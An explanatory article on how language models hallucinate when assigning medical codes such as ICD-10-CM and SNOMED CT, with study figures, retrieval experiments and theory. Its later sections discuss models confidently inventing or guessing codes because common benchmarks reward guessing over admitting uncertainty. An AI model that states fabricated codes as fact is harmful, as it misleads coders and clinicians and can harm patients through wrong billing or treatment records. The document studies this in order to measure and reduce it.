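# Hallucination when language models classify medical terms, and how looking things up is used to check it

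## What is medical classification, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

Medical classification means giving a disease, symptom, drug, procedure or test a label from a fixed list. The thing named in the text is the *medical entity*, and the list is the *label set*. In hospitals, trained coders do this work. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take about 30 minutes per inpatient case, and mistakes can cost a hospital revenue or lead to the wrong treatment. Developers therefore try to automate the task with large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text piece by piece. Label sets differ greatly, and the errors a model can make depend partly on which one it uses.

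### What goes in and what comes out

The most familiar task is assigning ICD-10-CM codes to a discharge note, the summary that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. ICD-10-CM is the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, and it has more than 70,000 codes for diagnoses and reasons for a visit. The codes are arranged in a tree, and the characters of each code give its place. In A22.7, the A stands for a chapter, the 22 for a category, and the 7 narrows it further. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why coding is hard. Motzfeldt and colleagues count 39 mentions of it across several chapters. The alphabetical index gives A22.7 for sepsis from anthrax and T81.44 for sepsis after a procedure, so the coder has to work out from the note how the patient developed it.

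Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), publish the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Under these guidelines, a coder first finds the term in the index and then verifies the code in the full list, because the index does not always give the full code. Codes have three to seven characters, and a code missing any required characters is invalid. T81.44, for example, needs a placeholder X and a seventh character for the stage of care, as in T81.44XA, before a hospital can bill with it.

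ICD-10-CM codes describe a whole visit, whereas entries in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, correspond to individual phrases. Matching a phrase to the entry with the same meaning is called *entity linking*. In the hospital notes used as test material in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), the word "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) links to concept 46621007, Atelectasis (disorder). SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?* gives a total of more than 360,000 concepts. SNOMED CT's concept numbers differ from ICD codes in that, according to SNOMED International's *SCTID representation*, nobody can infer anything about a concept's meaning from its digits. The September 2026 release of the National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* includes a map from over 142,000 concepts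 to ICD-10-CM.

In genetics, the input may already be a standard term. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a vocabulary of the abnormal features that doctors see in disease. Ghasemnejad, Argha and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,652 HPO terms by severity in *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification*. Tier 1 is the most severe of four tiers and includes features that shorten life in infancy. An orofacial cleft, a gap in the lip or palate, is Tier 3 because it interferes with feeding and speech. A thick eyebrow is Tier 4 because it doesn't affect how a person functions. About a third of the terms, such as headache, get no tier, mostly because the scheme deliberately excludes passing symptoms, laboratory results and acquired conditions.

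The label set can also have only two labels. A drug paired with a disease may be labelled an *indication*, meaning the drug treats the disease, or a *contraindication*, meaning the drug must not be used in people who have it. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives metformin and type 2 diabetes as an example of an indication. Its example of a contraindication is ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, and myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease that the drug can make worse.

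The number of possible labels affects what kind of error to expect. Four tiers or two relations fit easily in a model's instructions, but Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that the whole of ICD-10 would take more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model that has to produce one of 70,000 codes without seeing the list can produce a code that isn't on it. This should be rare when the model is shown only a few labels, and nearly every error will be a real label applied wrongly.

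### What depends on the label

Medical classification affects hospital payments, public health records, genetic screening and prescribing. CMS's *ERRATA* for the 2027 version of its hospital payment groups describe software that assigns each case to a group using the reported diagnosis and procedure codes and the patient's age, sex and discharge status. NLM's *Overview of SNOMED CT* lists the vocabulary as a US national standard for public health reporting and for problem lists, the running lists of conditions in patients' records. A wrong concept can therefore drop a patient from a disease registry or wrongly add one. Severity tiers affect which genes laboratories include in carrier screening panels, which test couples for their risk of having a child with a recessive disease. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics asks for at least moderate severity, but laboratories have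 interpreted such criteria very differently. A 2017 survey of 16 providers, which Ghasemnejad and colleagues cite, found panels of 41 to 1,792 conditions, with only three conditions common to all. Errors harm patients most directly in prescribing, where someone who overlooks a contraindication may give a patient a harmful drug.

### Five kinds of error

A label can be wrong in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

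| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A code that does not exist | 233604008 for pneumonia, whose SNOMED CT number is 233604007 | The number's last digit, or a search of the list |
| A deprecated code, once valid and since withdrawn | M72.2 for heel pain at a visit in November 2026 | The list in force on the day of the visit |
| A code from another label set | 787-2, from the laboratory-test catalogue LOINC, where the task calls for SNOMED CT | The list for the requested label set |
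| A real code that is wrong | "Infiltration (procedure)" for infiltrates in a patient's lung | Someone who understands the note |
| A right label with a false reason | Orofacial cleft in Tier 3 "because it is a sensory impairment" | Evidence on the stated reason |

Codes become deprecated through routine maintenance. For the year that began on October 1, 2026, the American authorities added 190 diagnosis codes to ICD-10-CM, deleted 30 and revised four, according to Physicians Practice's *10 FY 2027 ICD-10 changes that will bounce your claims* (2026). Until then, practices billed plantar fasciitis, the most common cause of heel pain, under M72.2. Three codes that record which foot is affected have replaced it, and a CMS list for the new year gives them as M67.A01 (right), M67.A02 (left) and M67.A09 (unspecified). There was no grace period, so claims with the old code could be refused from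 the first day. Whether a code is deprecated depends on the date of the visit, so M72.2 remains correct for an outpatient visit in September 2026, whenever the bill goes out.

A model can give a code that has the right meaning but comes from the wrong label set. Born and colleagues asked for SNOMED CT codes, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled the average volume of red blood cells with 787-2, the LOINC code for that measurement. They also found a less visible form of this error, in which models mixed in codes from the extensions of SNOMED CT that countries and companies publish, including the one from Britain's National Health Service. These codes are well formed and maintained, but an American hospital's system may not contain them.

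A computer can check for all of these using only lists, and the first check doesn't even need a list. Every SNOMED CT number ends in a check digit that software calculates from the digits before it. A made-up number has about one chance in ten of ending in the right digit, so this check catches most of them. The software then looks the code up in the release that applies to see whether it is present and active. If it is absent, older releases and other vocabularies show whether it was withdrawn, belongs elsewhere or never existed. CMS already runs a program of this general type, the Medicare Code Editor, to find code errors in hospital claims.

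Checking a code against a list of valid codes will not catch a real code that is wrong for the patient. If a patient develops sepsis after bowel surgery and the model returns A22.7, the code exists, is current and comes from the right label set, but the record now shows anthrax. The check will also miss an invented code that happens to match a real one. People also assign real codes that are wrong. The "infiltrates" example in the table comes from a public set of discharge notes with reference labels. The word was labelled with the code for a procedure, infiltration, until Born and colleagues replaced it with the concept for a lung finding on an X-ray.

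Whether a code is wrong also depends partly on convention. Under CMS and NCHS rules, the coder assigns a diagnosis code based on the doctor's statement that the patient has the condition, without checking it against clinical criteria. A code can therefore match the note even when the patient doesn't have the condition. In SNOMED CT, the problem is more often scope. A system may answer "Adverse reaction" where the reference label is "Adverse reaction to drug", and strict scoring counts that as fully wrong. Study results therefore measure agreement with reference labels, which are good but not perfect.

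A model can give the right label for a false reason, and this error is hard to see because the score measures only the label. In the severity scheme of Ghasemnejad and colleagues, each feature belongs to a category, and fixed rules turn the category into a tier. Tier 3 includes sensory impairments and physical malformations of appearance, such as a cleft, when they affect quality of life. A model that mistook such a cleft for a sensory impairment would still answer Tier 3 and be scored as correct. A laboratory that wants only the tier loses nothing in this case, but a geneticist who reads the explanation learns something false, and the same confusion may well produce a wrong tier for another term.

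### Which of these are hallucinations?

In general use, a hallucination is a confident output that is false or has no basis. All five errors can qualify under this definition if the model states them confidently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define the term about as broadly as possible, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content.

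Coding studies tend to define hallucination much more narrowly. Born and colleagues define their hallucination rate as the proportion of concept numbers in the output that do not exist in the American SNOMED CT release of March 2025. This includes invented codes and codes from other label sets, but not real codes with the wrong meaning, which they call alignment errors. The paper's abstract also lists deprecated codes as a type of hallucination, but withdrawn concepts stay in the release files with the status "inactive". For every model working without a list, the published rate is too small to include both the malformed codes and the inactive ones, so it must exclude most of the deprecated codes.

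A program can have a low hallucination rate in the narrow sense and still code very poorly. One that labelled every phrase in every note "pneumonia" would have a rate of zero. Ghasemnejad and colleagues and Rayeed and colleagues mostly report accuracy, the share of labels or answers that are right, so percentages from their studies cannot be compared directly with those from coding studies, which measure something different.

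### Memory, retrieval, agents and abstention

Experiments in this field mostly compare a model working alone with the same model using some source. A model's *memory* is what it can state without being given a document. It is also called parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval* means fetching passages or entries from an outside source and adding them to the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. Rayeed and colleagues call the two conditions "closed book" and "open book", as in school exams.

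An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop, choosing searches, reading the results and deciding when to answer. This term, too, is used loosely. Motzfeldt and colleagues call each of four fixed steps in a chain an agent, and all four run on the same model with different instructions.

*Abstention* is declining to give a label because the evidence does not settle it. A model can abstain only if the task gives it a way to do so. Rayeed and colleagues added "Not enough information to tell" to the options in their harder questions, and Born and colleagues told models in some of their tests to write nine zeros when unsure of a concept number. Using an "unspecified" ICD-10-CM code is not abstention. A coder who assigns M67.A09, for example, still commits to a diagnosis of plantar fasciitis and leaves only the foot unspecified.

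### How researchers count

Most tasks with several labels per document use three scores. Suppose a discharge note has ten true codes, and a model submits eight, of which six are right. *Precision* is the share of submitted codes that are right, 6/8 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of true codes that the model found, 6/10 = 0.60. *F1* combines them in a way that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

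The two wrong codes lower F1 by the same amount whether the model invented them or picked real codes that do not fit, so a reader cannot tell from F1 alone which of the five errors occurred. If the model had abstained on only those two codes, precision would have risen to 1.0 and F1 to 0.75, with recall still at 0.60. If it had also withheld correct codes, recall would have fallen.

F1 can be computed across many notes in two ways. *Micro* F1 pools the results for all codes into one score, so common diagnoses dominate it. *Macro* F1 computes a score for each code and averages them, so a code that occurs twice counts as much as one that occurs two thousand times. A model that correctly codes common diagnoses such as high blood pressure, but few rare ones, can have a high micro F1 and a low macro F1.

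Hallucination rates can also be counted in two ways, with very different results. Suppose a model writes 100 codes. Ninety are real but include only 30 distinct codes, and the other ten are invented and all different. The hallucination rate is 10% over all outputs, but 25% over distinct codes (10 out of 40). Born and colleagues report both and call the rate over distinct codes "macro-averaged", though this is not the averaging used in macro F1. The rate over all outputs is closer to what a hospital would see in its daily records, while the rate over distinct codes gives a better idea of how much of the range of codes the model uses is invented.

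## How often do models get medical codes wrong from memory alone?

An early large-scale measurement came from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. For *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) collected the more than 27,000 distinct billing codes that its hospitals had used over twelve months. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, the American list of procedure codes. In December 2023 the team gave several models the standard description of each code and asked for the code. This is about as easy as the task gets, because the model doesn't have to read a note or work out a diagnosis. The table shows how often the newest version of each model gave exactly the right code.

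| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.9% | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9% | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.7% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Most of the wrong answers were real codes. Of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers, 18.5% did not exist, or about 12% of all its answers for that list. Another 12.7% of the wrong answers were real but too vague for billing. GPT-4 most often got the first three characters right and made mistakes after that. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to repeat the same few codes, giving each of its wrong ICD-10-CM codes 94 times on average.

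These rates count every code equally, whether the hospitals used it once a year or every day. When Soroush and colleagues drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to their use, GPT-4 got 75.5% exactly right, more than twice its rate on the full list. A hospital would therefore see a lower error rate in its daily work than the table shows, with the errors concentrated in rarer conditions. But the study didn't test coding from a patient's note, which is where real coding starts, and the models are now three years old.

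### Newer models on hospital notes

Born and colleagues ran the most detailed count of invented codes, using Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models had to link phrases in discharge summaries to SNOMED CT. The collection has 272 summaries, of which 68 formed the test set, with 24,087 labelled phrases. Each model worked in four settings:

- **Positions.** The model reads the note, finds the medical phrases, gives the place of each one by counting characters, and writes a code.
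- **Mentions.** The model quotes each phrase instead of counting characters, and writes a code.
- **Phrases supplied.** The model receives the exact phrases, 50 at a time, and only has to write the codes.
- **Retrieval.** The model finds the phrases, a program looks up five candidate concepts for each, and the model picks one.

The next table shows the share of codes that did not exist in the American release of SNOMED CT, first among all codes the model wrote and then counting each distinct code once.

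| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Mentions | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 11 to 19% of all the codes the models wrote did not exist. Opus had the lowest rate, about one in nine, in the mentions setting. When each distinct code is counted only once, the rates rise to 19 to 55%, because the models wrote most of their invented codes only a few times each. Many real codes also appeared only once or twice, so a code's rarity does not show that it was invented.

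### What the invented codes look like

Nearly all of the nonexistent codes were malformed, meaning that they broke SNOMED CT's format rules, usually by ending in the wrong check digit. The paper's conclusion gives the malformed share as roughly a third of the erroneous codes, but dividing the rate of malformed codes by the rate of nonexistent codes in its tables gives 96 to 99% of distinct nonexistent codes, depending on the model and setting. The tables are more reliable because they report each case separately. The higher share is also better for hospitals, because malformed codes are the easiest errors to catch.

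Deprecated codes, counted separately from nonexistent ones, made up 3.6 to 4.7% of distinct codes in the three settings without retrieval, with little difference between models. For Sonnet in the positions setting, nonexistent and deprecated codes together made up almost 59% of the distinct codes it wrote.

When GPT-5.2 gave LOINC codes in place of SNOMED CT codes, the LOINC codes often stood for the wrong concept as well. For MCV, the average volume of red blood cells, it once gave the code for the largest dimension of a tumor.

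Sonnet used ten of SNOMED CT's national and company extensions in the positions setting. Opus used only two when it had the exact phrases, but one belongs to Britain's National Health Service and the other to Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company. About a dozen of the extensions the models used do not exist. Born and colleagues count extensions rather than codes, so it is hard to tell how common this error is.

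The phrases that most often led to invented codes were very similar across models. Most were short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, MCH (the average amount of hemoglobin in a red cell), RDW (how much red cells vary in size) and AnGap (the anion gap, calculated from the salts in the blood). SNOMED CT does have codes for many of the phrases that led to invented ones. Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases with the most invented codes for each model and setting, and in every case at least half of them appeared in the reference labels with a real code.

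The models invented codes almost as often for common concepts as for rare ones (a correlation of −0.04), and slightly more often for more specific concepts (0.09). The finding on common concepts is slightly at odds with the Mount Sinai results, where models did far better on common codes. The Mount Sinai study counted correct codes while this one counted codes that exist, but it's still unclear how much more reliable models are for common conditions.

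### Why supplying the exact phrases did not help

Models invented codes at a higher rate in most comparisons when the phrases were supplied, although one would expect the opposite. When each distinct code is counted once, the rate was higher in four of the six comparisons with the other two memory settings. GPT-5.2's rate was 38% with phrases supplied, against 19% and 28% in the other two settings. When every code is counted, including repeats, the rate was higher in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than three percentage points.

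The prompts may explain this result, which Born and colleagues call paradoxical. When the phrases were supplied, the model had to return exactly one code for each, with no option to decline. In the other two settings it could skip phrases, and in the positions setting it could also write nine zeros when unsure. The models skipped a lot of phrases, probably including many they would have coded badly. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of supplying exact phrases with the effect of requiring an answer, so I would not conclude from it that supplying exact phrases makes coding worse.

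### Real codes that are wrong

The models' wrong codes were more often real codes than invented ones. When the phrases were supplied, Opus gave the reference code for 45% of them, a nonexistent code for 14%, and a real code that did not match the reference for 41%. For Sonnet the three shares were 39%, 19% and 42%, and for GPT-5.2 they were 30%, 14% and 56%. If a program had deleted Opus's nonexistent codes, only 52% of the remaining codes would have been right.

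These accuracy figures should be read with caution. All but one of the study's authors work only for emtelligent, a company that sells a rival coding system, and they used that system to relabel the test notes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then removed 13% of the new labels as mistaken, including some that were valid. A model loses points if it divides phrases differently from emtelligent's system or prefers a broader concept. Born and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat their own system's F1 of 0.90 as a fair comparison. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, and a press release from emtelligent (2026) promotes its engine as a way to make language models code more accurately.

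The bias does not apply to the count of nonexistent codes, because whether a number is in the SNOMED CT release does not depend on the reference label. At most, the relabelling affected which phrases the models received in the setting that supplied them.

Born and colleagues found that extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, lowered accuracy on a small set of notes. This weakens another possible objection, that the models answered without it.

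### Retrieval with five candidates

In the retrieval setting, a program compared each phrase with the official names of SNOMED CT concepts. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The language model being tested then received the five closest concepts and chose one, or wrote nine zeros if none fitted. Opus and Sonnet each produced only one nonexistent code, and GPT-5.2 produced none. Deprecated codes fell below 1% of distinct codes.

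F1 also fell with retrieval. Opus dropped from 0.61 in the mentions setting to 0.23 with retrieval, GPT-5.2 from 0.55 to 0.19, and Sonnet from 0.44 to 0.22. On these numbers, retrieval seems to have replaced invented codes with a larger number of wrong or missing ones.

The setup was basic, however. The program searched for the phrase without its surrounding sentence and compared it only with official names. An abbreviation such as "Plt" has little in common with a name like "Platelet count (procedure)", and the model cannot choose the right concept if it is not among the five candidates retrieved. Born and colleagues always used five candidates and did not try to optimize the search, since they mainly wanted to see how retrieval affects invented codes.

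Their other accuracy measure also shows the opposite trend. For each concept, it divides the number of characters that both the model and the reference assign to that concept by the number that either one assigns to it, then averages the results over concepts. Opus rose from 9% in the mentions setting to 15% with retrieval, and from 27% to 45% when the team gave partial credit for concepts with related meanings. The other two models also improved on both versions, so many of the codes chosen with retrieval were probably close to the reference without matching it.

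The F1 of 0.61 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Opus coded 45% of phrases correctly when it was given all of them, but its recall was 55% when it had to find them itself. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with 30% and 45%. A model should not code more phrases correctly when it also has to find them. The score for the mentions setting may give credit for finding a phrase even when the code is wrong, in which case it can't be compared directly with the retrieval score.

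Retrieval raised F1 in a primary care test that used a more extensive search. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 437 Brazilian search phrases and ICPC-2, a list of about 1,300 categories for family doctors. The search covered 73,563 expressions, including everyday terms and acronyms, and returned at least ten results. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.43 from memory and about 0.70 or more with the results in its prompt, and most models almost never gave a nonexistent code. This was an easier test, because ICPC-2 is far smaller than SNOMED CT and the phrases came without notes. Still, it shows that retrieval can reduce invented codes and raise F1 at the same time. The drop that Born and colleagues found was measured with five candidates matched by name, so it is weak evidence about retrieval in general.

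### The newest models

For models released later in 2026, the available figures measure accuracy on ICD-10-CM. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests models on 2,755 patient records labelled by professional coders. The coders could use a lookup tool, but Vals AI doesn't describe one for the models, so they apparently worked from memory. The table shows some of the scores as of October 29, 2026, and includes the three models from the SNOMED CT study for comparison. Where Vals AI lists a model both with and without extended reasoning, the table gives the score with it.

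| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% |

*Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reported a best score of 55.9% in February, and the best score has risen since then. But newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored well below Opus 5. Extended reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6, which scored 48.2% without it.

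Most errors on MedCode are diagnoses that the model left out. Scores stay low even when Vals AI checks only the category, which is the first three characters of the code, so models have more trouble deciding what to code than recalling the exact characters. Rare codes are also a weak point. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 0.50 for Opus 4.6 on common ICD-10-CM codes from memory, and 0.18 on rare ones.

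Vals AI does not count nonexistent codes, and no such count appears to be public for GPT-6, the Claude 5 series or Gemini 4. The 11 to 19% rates therefore apply only to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT. The newest models may do better or worse.

### Other tasks and label sets

How often models invent codes also varies a good deal with the task. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (2026), Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the German procedure codes for 100 reports of brain tumor operations. With no other documents, it coded 44 reports correctly and produced 105 hallucinations, which in this study include real codes that do not fit the report. Across all five versions of the experiment, four of which added reference documents, slightly more than half of the hallucinations were nonexistent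 codes.

*Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* reports a much lower figure. Models including GPT-4o drew up code lists for studies of drug use and safety. Of their 364 errors, only five were malformed or nonexistent codes, while 268 were codes the models left out. A model is less likely to invent a code when it can leave one out, which fits the results from the setting with phrases supplied.

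Some developers have stopped relying on models for identifiers. For *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic cases, the team tried using Google's medical model MedGemma to assign concept numbers from UMLS, a system that links many medical vocabularies, but gave up because the model confidently produced numbers that do not exist. The software behind *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of patient records, checks each ICD-10-CM code the model suggests against the official table and discards every SNOMED CT number the model proposes.

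## Why does a model give a confident wrong label?

Four causes of confident false answers are relevant to medical labels. A model writes a code piece by piece, so it can produce one that does not exist. Some facts appear too rarely in training text for the model to learn them. The usual tests reward guessing. The internal signals that should stop a model from answering are often too weak. Researchers have directly tested only the first cause on medical codes. The medical evidence on rare facts is mixed, and the evidence for the last two causes comes from general questions, such as those about films or basketball players.

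### Models write codes piece by piece

A conventional classifier scores every label on a list and returns the one with the highest score, so it can pick the wrong label but not one that is missing from the list. A language model writes a code the way it writes other text, choosing a likely next token each time, so every token can be plausible even when the finished code doesn't exist. Born and colleagues compared the two designs on the same notes. KIRI, a dictionary-based program that won a public SNOMED CT linking competition, produced no nonexistent codes and reached an F1 of 0.78. The best language model working from memory reached 0.61. Training on notes labelled in the same way helped KIRI's F1, but it produced no nonexistent codes because of its design.

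SNOMED CT codes are especially hard to write from memory. Their digits carry no meaning, and the last is a check digit that depends on all the others, so a model that remembers most of a code still writes an invalid one. Many of the invented codes are probably slightly garbled copies of real ones. If the models wrote random digits, about one invented code in ten would end in the right check digit by luck, but fewer than 2% of the distinct nonexistent codes from the two Claude models met the format rules. The check digit catches every change to a single digit, so a copy with one wrong digit always fails. GPT-5.2 is a poor test of this explanation because it often wrote LOINC codes, which break the SNOMED CT format rules anyway.

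ICD-10-CM codes have more structure, which may be why GPT-4's mistakes in the Mount Sinai study mostly came after the first three characters. Many codes share the same beginning, so it appears often in training data, while the last characters are specific to one code.

If strings with little meaning cause errors, meaningful ones should reduce them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond ICD Codes*. They wrote a profile of each ICD code from its official description, its place in the hierarchy and its synonyms, and turned the profile into an embedding. A program then sorted the embeddings into three levels of nested groups, and each code's path through them became its new identifier. Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) became 40-109-0 and acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) became 40-109-1, so the two acute forms share the prefix 40-109. Chronic systolic heart failure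 (I50.22) became 40-110-0, although it is next to I50.21 in ICD-10-CM.

The team trained four small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on two collections of hospital notes. They trained one version of each model to write ICD codes directly and another to write the new identifiers, which a lookup table converted back into ICD codes. The new identifiers raised micro F1 in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.0 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller version of Google's Gemma 3 gained the most, rising from 48.5 to 56.5 on the newer notes, where the larger version gained only 1.7 points.

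The software let both versions write only valid codes, so this experiment tested only the choice of a wrong real code, which is a more common error than inventing one. The gain may come partly from extra training, since only the version with new identifiers practised matching identifiers to descriptions. The larger models gained less, so the effect on models the size of Claude or GPT could be small.

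### Facts that training text rarely states

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned its subject and its answer together. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues found a similar link between rarity and error, using the popularity of Wikipedia pages to measure rarity.

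Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain this mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing an answer with the seemingly easier task of judging whether one is correct.

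Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. A judge has to sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as this judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The theorem then says

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

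V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*. A model is calibrated here if the total probability it gives to the statements it accepts matches how often those statements occur in the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a judge can make. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability of more than 1/E. That statement has a weight of only 1/(2E) in the pile, because false statements fill half of it, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements as much total probability as they have in the data, but most of them are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

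For SNOMED CT, the correction V/E is tiny because a question about one concept has two valid answers, the right number and "I don't know", and more than 360,000 wrong ones, even counting only real concepts. Pretraining also keeps δ small, because a model badly calibrated in this sense can improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. If a judge cannot tell right numbers from wrong ones, it errs half the time and the bound approaches 100%. Short label lists need a separate theorem because V/E is no longer small. With C options and one right answer, the factor of 2 becomes 2(1 − 1/C), which is 1.5 for four severity tiers and 1 for a choice between indication and contraindication.

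A second theorem concerns *arbitrary facts*, those that nobody could work out from a pattern. Birthdays are the paper's main example. It puts the error rate at no less than roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts three corrections:

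error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

When N, the number of training facts, is one million, the third term is 0.12, so a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a hundred million facts, the term falls to 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum rises to about 18%. The bound is therefore informative only for large bodies of text.

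SNOMED CT numbers fit the definition of arbitrary facts almost perfectly. ICD-10-CM codes fit it only partly, because their first characters follow a pattern. Both theorems describe a model that has only been pretrained, but the models in the coding studies had also gone through *post-training*, in which developers teach a model behaviors such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty. Post-training can lower the error rate below the bound, but doing so makes the model less well calibrated.

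### Does rarity explain invented SNOMED CT codes?

Born and colleagues found that models were barely more likely to invent codes for uncommon concepts than for common ones, contrary to what the rarity explanation predicts. They estimated how common each concept is by running their company's software over 100,000 discharge summaries, then compared this with how often the models invented a code for the concept when the phrases were supplied. The correlation of −0.04 is statistically significant, but frequency explains only about 0.15% of the variation. They found no significant correlation with the frequency of the phrase itself, such as a particular abbreviation.

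Common blood tests led to the most invented codes. This rules out a simple version of the account, in which a model is reliable on the conditions and tests that hospitals mention every day.

It does not refute the theorem about facts seen once, because that theorem depends on how often the training text states the fact in question, here the concept together with its number. Doctors write "MCV" in many notes without adding its SNOMED CT number, so a concept can be very common in hospitals while its number is rare in the text that models learn from. A proper test would count how often each name appears with its number in the training data, but the developers of Claude and GPT-5.2 do not publish that data.

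The measurement also has weaknesses. The test notes average about six phrases per concept, and for a concept that appears once, the share of invented codes can only be 0 or 100%. This noise pulls any correlation toward zero. A model might also give a rare disease the real code of a common one, which a count of invented codes misses. Such errors would fit the much lower scores on rare codes in the Mount Sinai study and in the work of Yock and colleagues.

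The models invented slightly more codes for specific concepts than for general ones. This is weak evidence that rarity is a cause, since Born and colleagues suggest that general codes appear more often in training text. The tendency was strongest for Sonnet, which they describe as the smallest of the three models, but even there specificity explains less than 2% of the variation.

A model can also lack a fact for reasons other than rarity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version for *Nature*, discusses references to books and articles. Most publications appear in many places, including web pages, CVs and other papers, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that a neural network may store such items less reliably than a database. It also gives the example of counting letters,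 which is hard for models because they read tokens instead of letters. Medical codes may pose both problems, since a model has to store long strings exactly, and calculating a check digit requires working through a number digit by digit.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that lacks the knowledge to give the right code could still say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess that is probably wrong can raise the score and cannot lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little.

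Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above 0 only if p > L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

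L = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of a code should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% it should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2, which would give a threshold of 67%. The *Nature* version has 3.) The usual kind of test has no penalty, so its threshold is 0.

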